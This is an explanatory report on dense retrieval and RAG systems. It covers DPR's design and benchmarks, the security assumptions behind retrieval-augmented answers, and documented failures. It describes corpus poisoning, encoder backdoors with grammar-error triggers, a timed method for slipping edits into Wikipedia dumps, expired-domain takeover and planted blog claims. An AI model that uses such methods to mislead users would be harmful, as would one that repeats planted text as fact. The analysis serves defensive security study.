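# Security assumptions in dense passage retrieval and retrieval-augmented language systems

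## How a dense retriever finds passages, and what a language model does with them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages from an outside collection of text, or corpus, such as an encyclopaedia, a company's internal files or a set of web pages. A retriever searches the corpus and returns the few passages that look most relevant, and the language model (the generator) writes an answer from them. An operator can therefore change the system's answers by changing the corpus, without retraining any model. An attacker who can write to the corpus or tamper with the retriever also gains some influence over the answers.

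Long before language models, search engines ranked texts by the words they shared with the query, and BM25, a formula of this kind, is still the usual baseline. A dense retriever instead uses a neural network, the encoder, to turn every text into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding). It then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's vector. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give an example of the benefit, in which the retriever can match a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings to a passage that has only the word "villain". Their system, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), is a good example to study because the paper documents every step and later attacks target it.

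### From documents to an index

Documents must first be split into passages, because encoders cut off input beyond a maximum length. Karpukhin and colleagues removed tables, infoboxes and lists from the English Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018, then split each article into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words. This produced 21,015,324 passages, each with its article's title added at the front. The team also tried natural paragraphs, which did worse, and overlapping blocks, which did no better.

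Engineers now have more ways to split documents into chunks. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) lists several, including overlapping windows, splits where the topic shifts, and a "parent-child" scheme. In the parent-child scheme, the retriever matches a small chunk and the system gives the generator the larger section around it, which includes text the retriever never scored.

DPR encodes with two separate copies of BERT, an earlier language model that produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. One copy handles questions and the other handles passages. From each the system keeps a single vector, the one that belongs to a special marker at the start of the text, and this vector has 768 numbers, or dimensions. The similarity of a question q and a passage p is the dot product of their vectors. To compute it, multiply the numbers that stand at the same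 position and add up the results:

sim(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

The retriever encodes questions and passages separately, which makes the method practical. A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so an operator can compute all 21 million vectors in advance. For DPR, this took roughly 8.8 hours on eight GPUs. At four bytes per number, the vectors take up about 65 gigabytes. To add a passage later, the operator encodes it and stores its vector with the others, without changing either encoder. No step of the scoring uses information about who wrote the text.

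Comparing a question with every stored vector would take about 16 billion multiplications. Retrieval software avoids most of them by using an approximate nearest-neighbour index. DPR uses FAISS, an open-source library from Facebook, to build a kind of graph called HNSW, which links each vector to a limited number of neighbours. A search follows these links towards the question's vector, moving from a coarse layer down to finer ones. Baidya describes two other common techniques. An inverted file index (IVF) sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the question's vector, while product quantization compresses each vector into a short code. All of these techniques trade a little accuracy for speed, so a search can miss the nearest passage.

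With its index in memory, DPR processed 995 questions a second and returned 100 passages for each. BM25, run in the search library Lucene with its index in files, processed 23.7 questions a second per processor thread. But DPR took longer to prepare. Its vector index took 8.5 hours to build, not counting the time to encode the passages, while Lucene's index took half an hour.

### From passages to an answer

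In 2020 the component after the retriever was often a reader, which can only copy its answer from a passage. DPR's reader is a third BERT network. It takes the question joined to one passage at a time, gives the passage a selection score, and scores each stretch of text by how likely its first and last tokens are to begin and end the answer. The system outputs the best stretch from the passage with the highest selection score. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, the output matched the reference answer for 41.5% of questions when DPR supplied the passages and for 32.6% when BM25 did. Accuracy was highest with fifty passages per question, but using ten lowered it by less than a point.

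Karpukhin and colleagues mention work that combined DPR with the text-generating models BART and T5, the arrangement that became RAG. The software puts the top k passages into the prompt with the question, and the generator writes an answer from this text without using the vectors. A passage's words can therefore affect the answer only if the retriever first selects the passage by its vector.

*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that a downstream reader cannot recover if the retriever returns no text that contains the answer. This is strictly true only for a reader that copies its answer from the retrieved text. A modern generator may still answer, correctly or incorrectly, from what it learned in training.

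### Training the encoders

General pretraining does not teach BERT to place a question near its answer, so DPR needs a further round of training. Each example holds a question, one correct passage and several wrong ones, called negatives. The training objective, a contrastive loss, raises the question's similarity to the correct passage and lowers its similarity to the others:

L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / ( exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁⁻) + … + exp(sₙ⁻) ) ]

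Here s⁺ is the score of the correct passage, and s₁⁻ to sₙ⁻ are the scores of the n negatives. The fraction in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the correct passage among all n + 1 passages.

In a two-dimensional example, the question has the vector (1, 0), the correct passage has (0.95, 0.31) and a single wrong passage has (0.30, 0.95). The scores are 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.31 = 0.95 and 1 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.30. Their exponentials are about 2.59 and 1.35, so the probability of the correct passage is 2.59 / (2.59 + 1.35), or about 0.66, and the loss is about 0.42. The correct passage already ranks first, but the loss is still well above zero, so further training would pull the correct passage towards the question and push the wrong one away.

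How much the retriever learns from an example depends on the wrong passage's score. The loss would be only 0.21 if that passage scored −0.50, but 0.67 if it scored 0.90, almost as high as the correct one. A wrong passage that scores this close to the correct one is called a hard negative.

DPR takes most of its negatives from the batch, the group of 128 questions that it processes at once. For each question, the correct passages for the other 127 serve as negatives. These in-batch negatives require little extra computation, because the encoder has to process those passages anyway, and one matrix multiplication gives all 128 × 128 scores, with the correct pairs on the diagonal. DPR also uses BM25 to add one hard negative per question, a top-ranked passage that shares many of the question's words but lacks the answer. The loss compares every question in the batch with all 128 hard negatives.

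The team measured the effect by top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the k highest-ranked passages contains the answer. On the development questions of Natural Questions, seven negatives from outside the batch gave a top-20 accuracy of 63 to 64%, whether the team chose them at random, by BM25 or from the correct passages of other questions. Seven from within the batch gave 69.1% and 127 gave 73.0%. One BM25 negative per question lifted this to 78.0%, and in a smaller batch a second one did not help. (The choice of negatives also bears on how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor in the encoder.)

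On Natural Questions, DPR beat BM25 on the development set after training on only 1,000 of the 58,880 training questions. Three of the five datasets in the study supply questions and answers but no hand-labeled passages, so for these the team treated the highest-ranked BM25 passage containing the answer as correct.

### BM25 and the measured gain

BM25 gives a passage d the following score for a query, where the sum runs over the words t of the query:

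BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) )

Here f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length in the corpus. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger when fewer passages contain t, so a rare surname counts for far more than "the". The constant b sets how strongly the formula penalizes long passages, and k₁ limits the gain from repetition. With the DPR team's k₁ of 0.9, ten occurrences of a word in a passage of average length count for about 1.7 times as much as one, and the ratio stays below 1.9 however often the word is repeated.

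DPR became known for outperforming BM25. Trained on Natural Questions alone, it reached a top-20 accuracy of 78.4% on the test questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against DPR's 63.2%. SQuAD's annotators wrote each question while looking at the paragraph that answers it. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that BM25 did better there because the questions repeat the paragraphs' wording and because the data come from only about 500 Wikipedia articles.

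Part of DPR's lead over BM25 on the other datasets came from a weak BM25 baseline. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the released DPR encoders in their own software. They reproduced DPR's results, but BM25 scored higher on all five datasets than the original paper had reported, by more than nine points on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They could not determine why, because the original BM25 code was not public. They also found that a hybrid, which ranks passages by a weighted sum of the dense and BM25 scores, beat either method alone, whereas the original paper had found little benefit.

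| Top-20 accuracy, % | BM25, Karpukhin and colleagues | BM25, Ma and colleagues | DPR, Ma and colleagues | Hybrid, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.0 |

The DPR column gives results for a model trained on the first four datasets together, so its 52.0% on SQuAD is for data the model was not trained on. The hybrid gains because the two methods find mostly different passages. On Natural Questions, only about 6% of the passages in their combined top-20 lists appear in both.

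Hybrids have since become common. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) surveyed search software documentation in September 2026 and found that most of it recommends combining BM25 with a dense retriever. The usual method is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the retrievers' scores and sums 1/(60 + rank) for each passage across the two lists. An attacker who plants a passage in such a system may therefore have to contend with BM25's word matching as well as the encoder.

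### Cosine, token vectors and rerankers

The dot product depends on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. Multiplying the wrong passage's vector in the earlier example by four gives (1.20, 3.80) and raises its score from 0.30 to 1.20, above the correct passage's 0.95. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so the longer vector still scores about 0.30. When all vectors have length one, the two measures are equal.

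Cosine did worse than the dot product in the DPR team's tests, probably because scores between −1 and 1 leave the loss little room to separate one correct passage from many wrong ones. Developers who train with cosine usually multiply the scores by a constant first. The difference in quality has since nearly vanished. *Pretrained Models*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source library Sentence Transformers, lists two versions of the same question-answering encoder. The one tuned for the dot product has an average search score of 57.60, and the one with vectors of length one has 57.46.

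A multi-vector retriever keeps one vector per token, whereas DPR keeps one per passage. *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) finds the highest cosine similarity between each query token and any token in the passage, then adds up these maxima. The score can reflect single words that one vector for the whole passage might blur. The system can still index passages in advance, but the index has to hold many more vectors.

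A reranker processes the query and the passage together. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) describes the standard form, also called a cross-encoder. BM25 fetches perhaps a thousand candidates, and a BERT model takes the query joined to each candidate in turn and outputs the probability that the candidate is relevant. The model can compare every word of the query with every word of the passage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this requires a full pass through the network for every pair, with nothing to store in advance. Over DPR's corpus that would mean 21 million passes per question, so rerankers are applied only to a short list and cannot recover a passage that the retriever leaves out.

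### Encoders in use in 2026

Small open models are still downloaded very often. The *Models* listing on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, showed 155 million downloads for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an encoder with 22.7 million parameters. The software vendor Cloudsmith (2026) ranked it as the site's most downloaded model in January 2026. Automated systems inflate download counts by fetching the same file repeatedly, so the counts are a poor measure of the number of deployments.

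Newer open encoders are larger. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, from 2025, has 596 million parameters and produces vectors of 1,024 dimensions. Chauhan and Agarwal compared both models with BM25 on seven test collections, ranging from financial questions to biomedical papers. The Qwen model ranked relevant documents better than BM25 on all seven. The smaller model did worse than BM25 on three, and much worse on one of them, a set of COVID-19 literature. Good current encoders therefore keep the advantage DPR had over word matching, but not every encoder in use does.

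Other operators rent an encoder from a company and send text to it over the internet. VentureBeat describes OpenAI's text-embedding-3 series as widely used. Google's main offer, which Choi and Duerig (2026) announced in March in *Gemini Embedding 2*, places text, images, video, audio and documents in one vector space. Löber, Loher and colleagues (2026) reported its general release in April in *Building with Gemini Embedding 2*. According to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model*, it accepts up to 8,192 tokens and returns vectors of 128 to 3,072 dimensions. Open libraries also include multi-vector encoders and learned sparse encoders. The sparse encoders assign weights to vocabulary words, so they resemble BM25 in form.

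An attacker can download and study the weights of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but a commercial embedding service normally gives its customers only the vectors.

### The basic vocabulary of attacks

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines corpus poisoning as inserting passages into the corpus while leaving the retriever unchanged. Training-data poisoning alters the examples the encoder learns from. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as the grammar errors in *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024). A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change of wording would change the score, while a black-box attacker lacks them and has to work from the model's outputs or from a different model. An adversarial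 passage is a text that the attacker wrote or optimised to rank high for chosen queries. The attack success rate is the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears in the top k results.

This last measure is calculated like top-k accuracy, with the planted passage in place of the answer. A query can count towards both measures, since a list of 20 passages can include both a correct passage and a planted one. A planted passage counts the same at rank 20 as at rank 1.

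## What retrieval-augmented systems take for granted

An attack on a retrieval system succeeds by breaking a condition its designers took for granted. Six such conditions matter for the systems described above. Neither the DPR paper nor the RAG paper lists them, but each condition follows from a design choice or from how the authors measured success.

1. Similarity tracks relevance. The closer a passage's vector lies to the question's vector, the more useful the passage is for answering the question, even if someone wrote the passage to exploit the score.
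2. A relevant passage is also true and harmless.
3. The authors of the corpus do not write for the retriever. They write for human readers, with no eye to how an encoder will score the text.
4. Nobody has tampered with the encoder or its training data.
5. Stored vectors disclose nothing about the texts behind them.
6. The generator discounts bad passages. False, irrelevant or hostile text in the prompt has little effect on the answer.

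Some of these assumptions matter less when others hold. If assumption 3 holds, nobody writes text to exploit the score, so assumption 1 only has to hold for ordinary prose. A system can also tolerate a failure of assumption 2 if assumption 6 holds, because the false passage then does not change the answer.

### Where the assumptions enter the design

A dense retriever ranks passages by similarity alone, so it depends on assumption 1 for every query. DPR's training data pair each question with one correct Wikipedia passage, and Karpukhin and colleagues treat all others as "irrelevant by default". None of these passages was written to score high without deserving it, so the training doesn't teach the encoder to rank such passages low. Attackers exploit this gap by optimising passages against an encoder.

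The two labels also cannot mark a passage as relevant but wrong, which is where assumption 2 applies. Top-k accuracy has the same limitation because it checks only for the answer string. For the question "Who wrote Frankenstein?", a passage arguing that Mary Shelley did not write it would count as correct, and so would a passage about her grave. A list with two false passages above a true one would still get the full score.

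For the datasets without hand-labeled passages, the team also used the answer string to select training examples, and discarded a question if none of BM25's top 100 passages contained the string. Natural Questions does have hand-labeled passages, and choosing the correct passage by string match instead lowered top-k accuracy by only about one point. That suggests string matching is harmless within Wikipedia, although the accuracy measure relies on the same string match.

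Assumption 3 follows from the choice of corpus. DPR appeared in 2020, so the people who wrote Wikipedia before 20 December 2018 could not have tailored their text to it.

Developers make assumption 4 when they reuse each other's models. Karpukhin and colleagues released their trained encoders, and Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) used them to build the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. They trained the question encoder further, together with the generator, but left the passage encoder and the index unchanged because each update to that encoder would have required re-encoding 21 million passages. A backdoor in the downloaded passage encoder would therefore have stayed in the finished system.

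Assumption 5 was harmless for these two teams because their vectors encoded a public encyclopaedia. It matters when an operator indexes private documents the same way. Lewis and colleagues suggest giving RAG a medical index. If that index held patient records, anyone who could reconstruct text from stolen vectors could read those records.

Assumption 6 concerns the last step, and the original RAG system handles that step with a formula. In its simpler version, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

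p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top k passages z. The second factor is the probability that the generator writes y when it reads passage z. The first is the passage's weight, which is proportional to the exponential of its dot product with the question. Suppose three passages score 12, 11 and 10. Their weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the top passage is false and leads the generator to a wrong answer with probability 0.9, while the other two do so with probability 0.05, the wrong answer gets a total probability of about 0.62. If the false passage comes third, the total drops to about 0.13. The weight measures only similarity, but it decides how much each passage counts towards the answer. Someone who can raise a passage's score can also raise its influence.

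DPR's reader is trained to select one correct passage over 23 wrong ones for each question, all from the retriever's top 100. The wrong ones are Wikipedia passages that don't contain the answer, so the reader learns to reject irrelevant text but not false text. It takes its answer from a single passage, so one well-chosen false passage is enough to make that answer wrong. Later systems put all the passages into one prompt and leave any discounting of false ones to the generator.

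### What the first papers claimed, and what they only implied

In their broader impact statement, Lewis and colleagues wrote that RAG is "more strongly grounded in real factual knowledge (in this case Wikipedia)", so that it hallucinates less and gives more control over its output. To support the comparison, they had human raters compare 452 pairs of Jeopardy-style quiz questions, one written by RAG and one by BART, the same kind of generator without retrieval. A statement counted as factual if trusted outside sources could corroborate it. The raters judged RAG's question more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART's in 7.1%. In the remaining half, they found both good or both poor, or did not agree. Retrieval from Wikipedia therefore made this generator more accurate, but the experiment did not include a corpus with planted errors.

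In the same statement, the team concedes that Wikipedia or any other source "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias", which means assumption 2 sometimes fails. The harms they then list (fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing) all come from people who use the generator to produce text. The list does not include an outsider who writes to the index, although the paper presents a "human-writable" index as a key feature.

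One experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how much replacing the index can change RAG's answers. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked RAG questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", once with an index from each date. With the 2016 index, 70% of the answers named the 2016 office-holder and 4% named the 2018 one. With the 2018 index, 68% named the 2018 office-holder and 12% named the 2016 one. Lewis and colleagues reasonably present this as an easy way to keep a system current. But the answers usually followed whichever index RAG was given, and the experiment gives no reason to think they would follow a falsified one any less.

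Later descriptions claimed more than the original RAG paper did. In *Whispers in Grammars*, another version of the paper on grammar-error triggers, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) write that retrieval-augmented models "promise to deliver verified, trustworthy, and up-to-date results", citing Lewis and colleagues among others. The index swap supports "up-to-date", but nothing in the RAG paper supports "verified", since no component checks whether a passage is true. Long and colleagues also point out that corpora commonly come from openly accessible web sources, where an attacker can add text.

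The DPR paper aims to retrieve passages that contain answers and reports how often it succeeds. Its evaluation implies that such passages are also trustworthy, but the text does not state this.

Using a frozen copy of Wikipedia was a reasonable simplification for DPR. It let other teams compare their retrievers with DPR directly on the same 21 million passages, and a study of ranking quality does not need to consider hostile authors. Operators make a mistake when they expect the accuracy figures from that setting to hold for a corpus that strangers can edit.

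### The argument that grounding makes answers reliable

The argument for trusting a retrieval-augmented answer is roughly that the system looked it up in a good source, so it is probably right, and the user can check it. Stated in full, the argument has five premises, which depend on different assumptions.

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A. The corpus contains an accurate passage that answers the question | Good coverage, and assumption 3 wherever outsiders can overwrite text |
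| B. The retriever places that passage in the top k | Assumptions 1 and 4 |
| C. The other passages in the top k are true and harmless | Assumption 2, and assumption 3 wherever outsiders can add text |
| D. The generator follows the accurate passage and is not misled by the rest | Assumption 6 |
| E. The user can verify the answer from the passages | Assumption 2 |

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. Premise C can fail without harm as long as D holds, but D is hard to satisfy. The generator must let a passage override what it learned in training when the passage correctly names a new president, but not when it contains a planted lie. The two passages may look exactly alike, and the prompt may not indicate which one is true. How well current generators manage this is an empirical question, which a separate literature studies.

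Premise E is weaker than it sounds. Karpukhin and colleagues say that one benefit of retrieval is that the passages give users the context to verify an answer. A user can read the passage to verify that the answer matches it, but needs a second source to find out whether the passage is right.

The argument can support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that retrieval makes answers more accurate on average. This requires the assumptions to hold only most of the time, and the experiments of Lewis and colleagues support it. The second is that a user can rely on a particular answer because it rests on a source. This requires the assumptions to hold for that specific question, and an attacker can choose which question to target. A system could answer 99% of test questions correctly and still fail on a question about a certain company's product if an attacker has targeted that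 question.

Assumption 5 supports none of the premises. It protects the documents, and an answer can be perfectly accurate while the index behind it leaks.

### Relevant passages that are false or harmful

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes from search results. One advised users whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an apparent joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

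Google explained in its post *AI Overviews* that the feature works with its main web ranking systems and is "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results". The glue advice fits that description, because a web result did back it up. Google conceded that some overviews had drawn on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums. It described a similar failure with the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked before. Almost the only page on the subject was a satirical piece that a geological software company had republished on its website. Google calls this a data void, a topic on which little good material exists. Premise A of the grounding argument already fails in a data void, and the retriever returns the closest text available.

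The Reddit user who posted the joke was not writing for a search system that would appear a decade later, so Assumption 3 held. The answer was still wrong because the post was relevant but false. The case is weaker evidence about dense retrieval in particular, since Google's ranking uses much more than the similarity of two vectors.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on user-generated content in answers that could mislead. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reported that the advice persisted into June. 9to5Google found that AI Overviews were by then repeating it from news articles about the glue affair. These articles were accurate and highly relevant to a question about glue and pizza, but they quoted the bad answer. A generator can therefore produce a false answer from accurate passages if it misinterprets why a sentence is there.

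Outsiders cannot easily establish how often such failures occur. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that showed an overview, and said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake. But the policy concerns harmful or obscene material, so the figure does not measure how many overviews were wrong.

Assumption 2 also requires that relevant passages be harmless. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested whether retrievers distinguish harmful passages from harmless ones. They took 520 malicious requests from the AdvBench test set and had a language model without strong safeguards write one matching passage for each. They mixed these passages into others from the 2018 Wikipedia dump, then measured how often six retrievers found the matching passage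 for each request and, for comparison, how often they found answers to ordinary questions.

| Retriever | Matching harmful passage ranked first, % | Matching harmful passage in top five, % | Natural Questions answered by first passage, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96 | 34.42 | 44.52 |
| Contriever | 50.19 | 71.92 | 40.58 |
| Promptriever | 49.23 | 78.08 | 50.22 |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69 | 78.46 | 62.66 |
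| NV-Embed | 59.04 | 78.46 | 59.61 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.92 | 50.91 |

The last four are fine-tuned from large language models, and the models underlying Promptriever and LLM2Vec had been through safety training. Very little of that training carried over. Both retrievers ranked a harmful passage first for more than 99% of the requests, though it was not always the matching passage.

BehnamGhader and colleagues conclude that a retriever's performance on ordinary queries correlates strongly with its performance on harmful ones. A positive correlation is plausible, since a similarity score contains nothing that would separate the two. But the study covers only six retrievers, and the pattern among them is loose. Contriever does slightly worse than DPR on the first-passage measure for Natural Questions but finds the matching harmful passage three times as often. DPR's low figure is probably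 due to its training on short factual questions, which look little like AdvBench's commands, rather than to any filtering of harmful requests.

Some newer retrievers accept instructions along with the query, such as a request for passages of a particular kind. Researchers tested whether this makes harmful searches more precise. They generated ten different harmful passages for each of 50 requests, such as ten ways to build the same device with different materials, and wrote a specific query for each passage. Promptriever placed the intended passage at an average rank of 2.09, where 0 is the most similar. The researchers also gave retrieved passages to generators with safety training. When Llama3-8B-Instruct had ten passages in its prompt, an automatic classifier flagged 67.12% of its responses as harmful.

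The harmful passages were machine-written, each to match a particular request, which makes them easier to find than scattered material on real websites. Retrievers may also favour machine-written text, a limitation the team acknowledges. The percentages are a poor guide to what a real web search would return, but they do show that these retrievers do not screen out harmful text in the corpus when someone asks for it. An operator who wants harmless results has to remove harmful text from the corpus or filter the results.

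### Authors who write for the machine

Assumption 3 can fail even for Wikipedia, where volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could get around these volunteers. The paper is about training data, but the weakness is in the Wikipedia dumps, which retrieval corpora also come from.

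Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and offers complete copies, called dumps, instead. At the time of the study, it made dumps of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and DPR uses one from a 20th. Several parallel jobs copied the articles in order of ID number, which took nearly a day. If a false edit was live when a job reached the article, it stayed in the dump even if a volunteer removed it from the website a minute later.

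An attacker therefore needs to know when the job will reach a given article. Wikimedia publishes the start time of each dump, and the jobs run at nearly the same speed every time. If t₀ is the start of the new dump, the article's turn comes at about

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where the bracket is the time the previous dump took to reach it. If the last dump got to an article 6 hours and 40 minutes after starting, and the new one starts at midnight, the attacker should expect the copy at about 6:40. Wikimedia does not publish the time at which it copied each article, but Carlini and colleagues could infer it by checking which edits had made it into the previous dump and which had just missed it. Most of their predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

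The attacker then has to time the edit to land shortly before the dump copies the article, so that volunteers have little time to revert it. The team examined 18 months of edits and estimated that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Allowing for uncertainty about the copying times, they calculated that an attacker who made one well-timed edit to each article could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier targets, mostly because smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Across all 35, the share that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

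Carlini and colleagues made no edits, for ethical reasons, so all of these results are calculated. They say that nobody would reach 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits the rate of edits and blocks offending addresses. These limits matter less for an attack on retrieval, because someone who wants to change the answer to one question needs to alter only one article and can try again at the next dump.

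A frozen copy is safe from edits made after its date, but it preserves any vandalism that was live on that date. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or wait for trusted moderators' corrections before releasing each copy. They estimated that waiting five minutes would catch 50% of bad edits and waiting a day would catch 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before publication.

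Attackers can also alter a corpus drawn from the open web by buying expired domains. Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve something else. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset that one study examined. A text corpus that an operator refreshes from a saved list of addresses has the same weakness. Checksums would detect the substitution, but they would also flag harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the original file exactly. The researchers looked for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains in this way and found none.

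On the open web, people have written for the retriever as long as search engines have existed. Search-engine optimisation means writing and arranging pages so that they rank high, and much of it is legitimate. Roytburg recalls an early prank, in which a search for "miserable failure" in 2005 returned the official biography of President George W. Bush. Google now plans on the basis that assumption 3 is false. It has banned what it calls scaled content abuse, the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings (Google, 2024), and its current spam policy also covers attempts to manipulate the answers of generative AI in Search. According to PPC Land (2026), that wording dates from 15 May 2026 and only clarified existing rules.

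In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little effort it can take to get chatbots to repeat a false claim. According to his account, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026), he spent 20 minutes on an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews among the systems that presented it as fact.

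Germain needed neither an optimised passage nor any knowledge of an encoder. He picked an easy target, a data void with no competing page. A false claim about a well-covered subject would have had to outrank accurate ones. But commercial questions often have thin coverage too. In an interview with Scientific American, Germain cited a study of questions about the best product of some kind, which found that in something like 44% of cases ChatGPT cited a post on a company's own blog that ranked the company first. He also pointed out that a search engine at least takes users to the page, where they can see that the author is praising himself, whereas a chatbot's answer may leave that out.

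After the BBC report, Gizmodo found that Google's overview no longer credited any journalist with the title and that ChatGPT no longer repeated Germain's claim. When questioned further, Google's overview mentioned a case of misinformation about a hot-dog-eating reporter, but it linked neither to his blog nor to the BBC article that exposed it.

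## Retrieval errors that need no attacker

Retrievers also return wrong passages when nobody is trying to mislead them. Reliability is how well a system performs on average, on the inputs it ordinarily receives. Security is how well it performs in the worst case, when someone chooses part of the input to make it fail. Let m(q, C) measure the quality of the results for query q on corpus C, and let A be a set of passages that an attacker could add. Then

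reliability = average of m(q, C) over ordinary queries q

security = lowest value of m(q, C ∪ A) over the targeted queries q and the possible sets A

A retriever can be accurate without resisting planted pages, and vice versa. If a support site's retriever finds the right page for 9,800 of 10,000 test questions, and five of those 9,800 ask about the recall of a particular pump, a planted page that displaces the right one for all five lowers accuracy from 98% to 97.95%. Hardly anyone would notice the change, but every customer who asks about the recall would get the wrong page. A retriever that ranked passages from oldest to newest would resist this attack because it would put any newly planted page last, but it would be useless for search.

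### Rare names and unfamiliar subjects

DPR's lead over BM25 on Natural Questions did not carry over to simple questions about rare people and places. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) turned facts from the public database Wikidata into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". Their test set, EntityQuestions, covers 24 relations with up to 1,000 questions each, and every fact has a supporting sentence in Wikipedia.

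| Top-20 accuracy, % | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| What is the capital of … ? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Where was … born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |

The team then sorted entities into eight groups by the number of Wikipedia links that point to them. DPR did well on the most-linked entities, but its performance dropped quickly as entities became rarer. The performance of BM25, which gives extra weight to rare words, changed much less.

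Further training improved DPR mainly on the type of question it was trained on. Training on birthplace questions about other people raised its accuracy on such questions from 25.4% to 73.9%, although the training facts and test facts had no words in common. But its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, and its average on EntityQuestions reached only 56.2%. Mixing the original questions back in lowered that average to 47.4%, below its level before the further training.

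Most of the gain on birthplaces came from the passage encoder. Updating it alone gave 72.8%, while updating the question encoder alone gave 45.4%. The original RAG system updated only the question encoder. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) avoid the problem by looking up documents using the entities named in the question, without comparing the question with the documents. They report more accurate answers.

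*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark by Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, showed a similar weakness across subjects. The team tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets from varied fields without training them on those datasets first. BM25 was a robust baseline, and dense retrievers often did worse than other approaches. Rerankers and multi-vector retrievers did best on average but required a lot of computation.

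### What has improved since 2021

Many new retrievers adapt a large language model instead of BERT. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared six of these with two smaller encoders and BM25 on 30 datasets. They measured nDCG@10, which is highest when the relevant passages are at the top of the first ten results. The table shows these scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for six of the nine systems.

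| Retriever | BEIR, average of 13 datasets | Touché-2020 (part of BEIR) | BRIGHT, average | BrowseComp-Plus, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Contriever | 47.3 | 20.5 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| BGE-M3 | 50.3 | 22.1 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 64.9 | 35.7 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| GTE (7B) | 62.8 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 17.6 |
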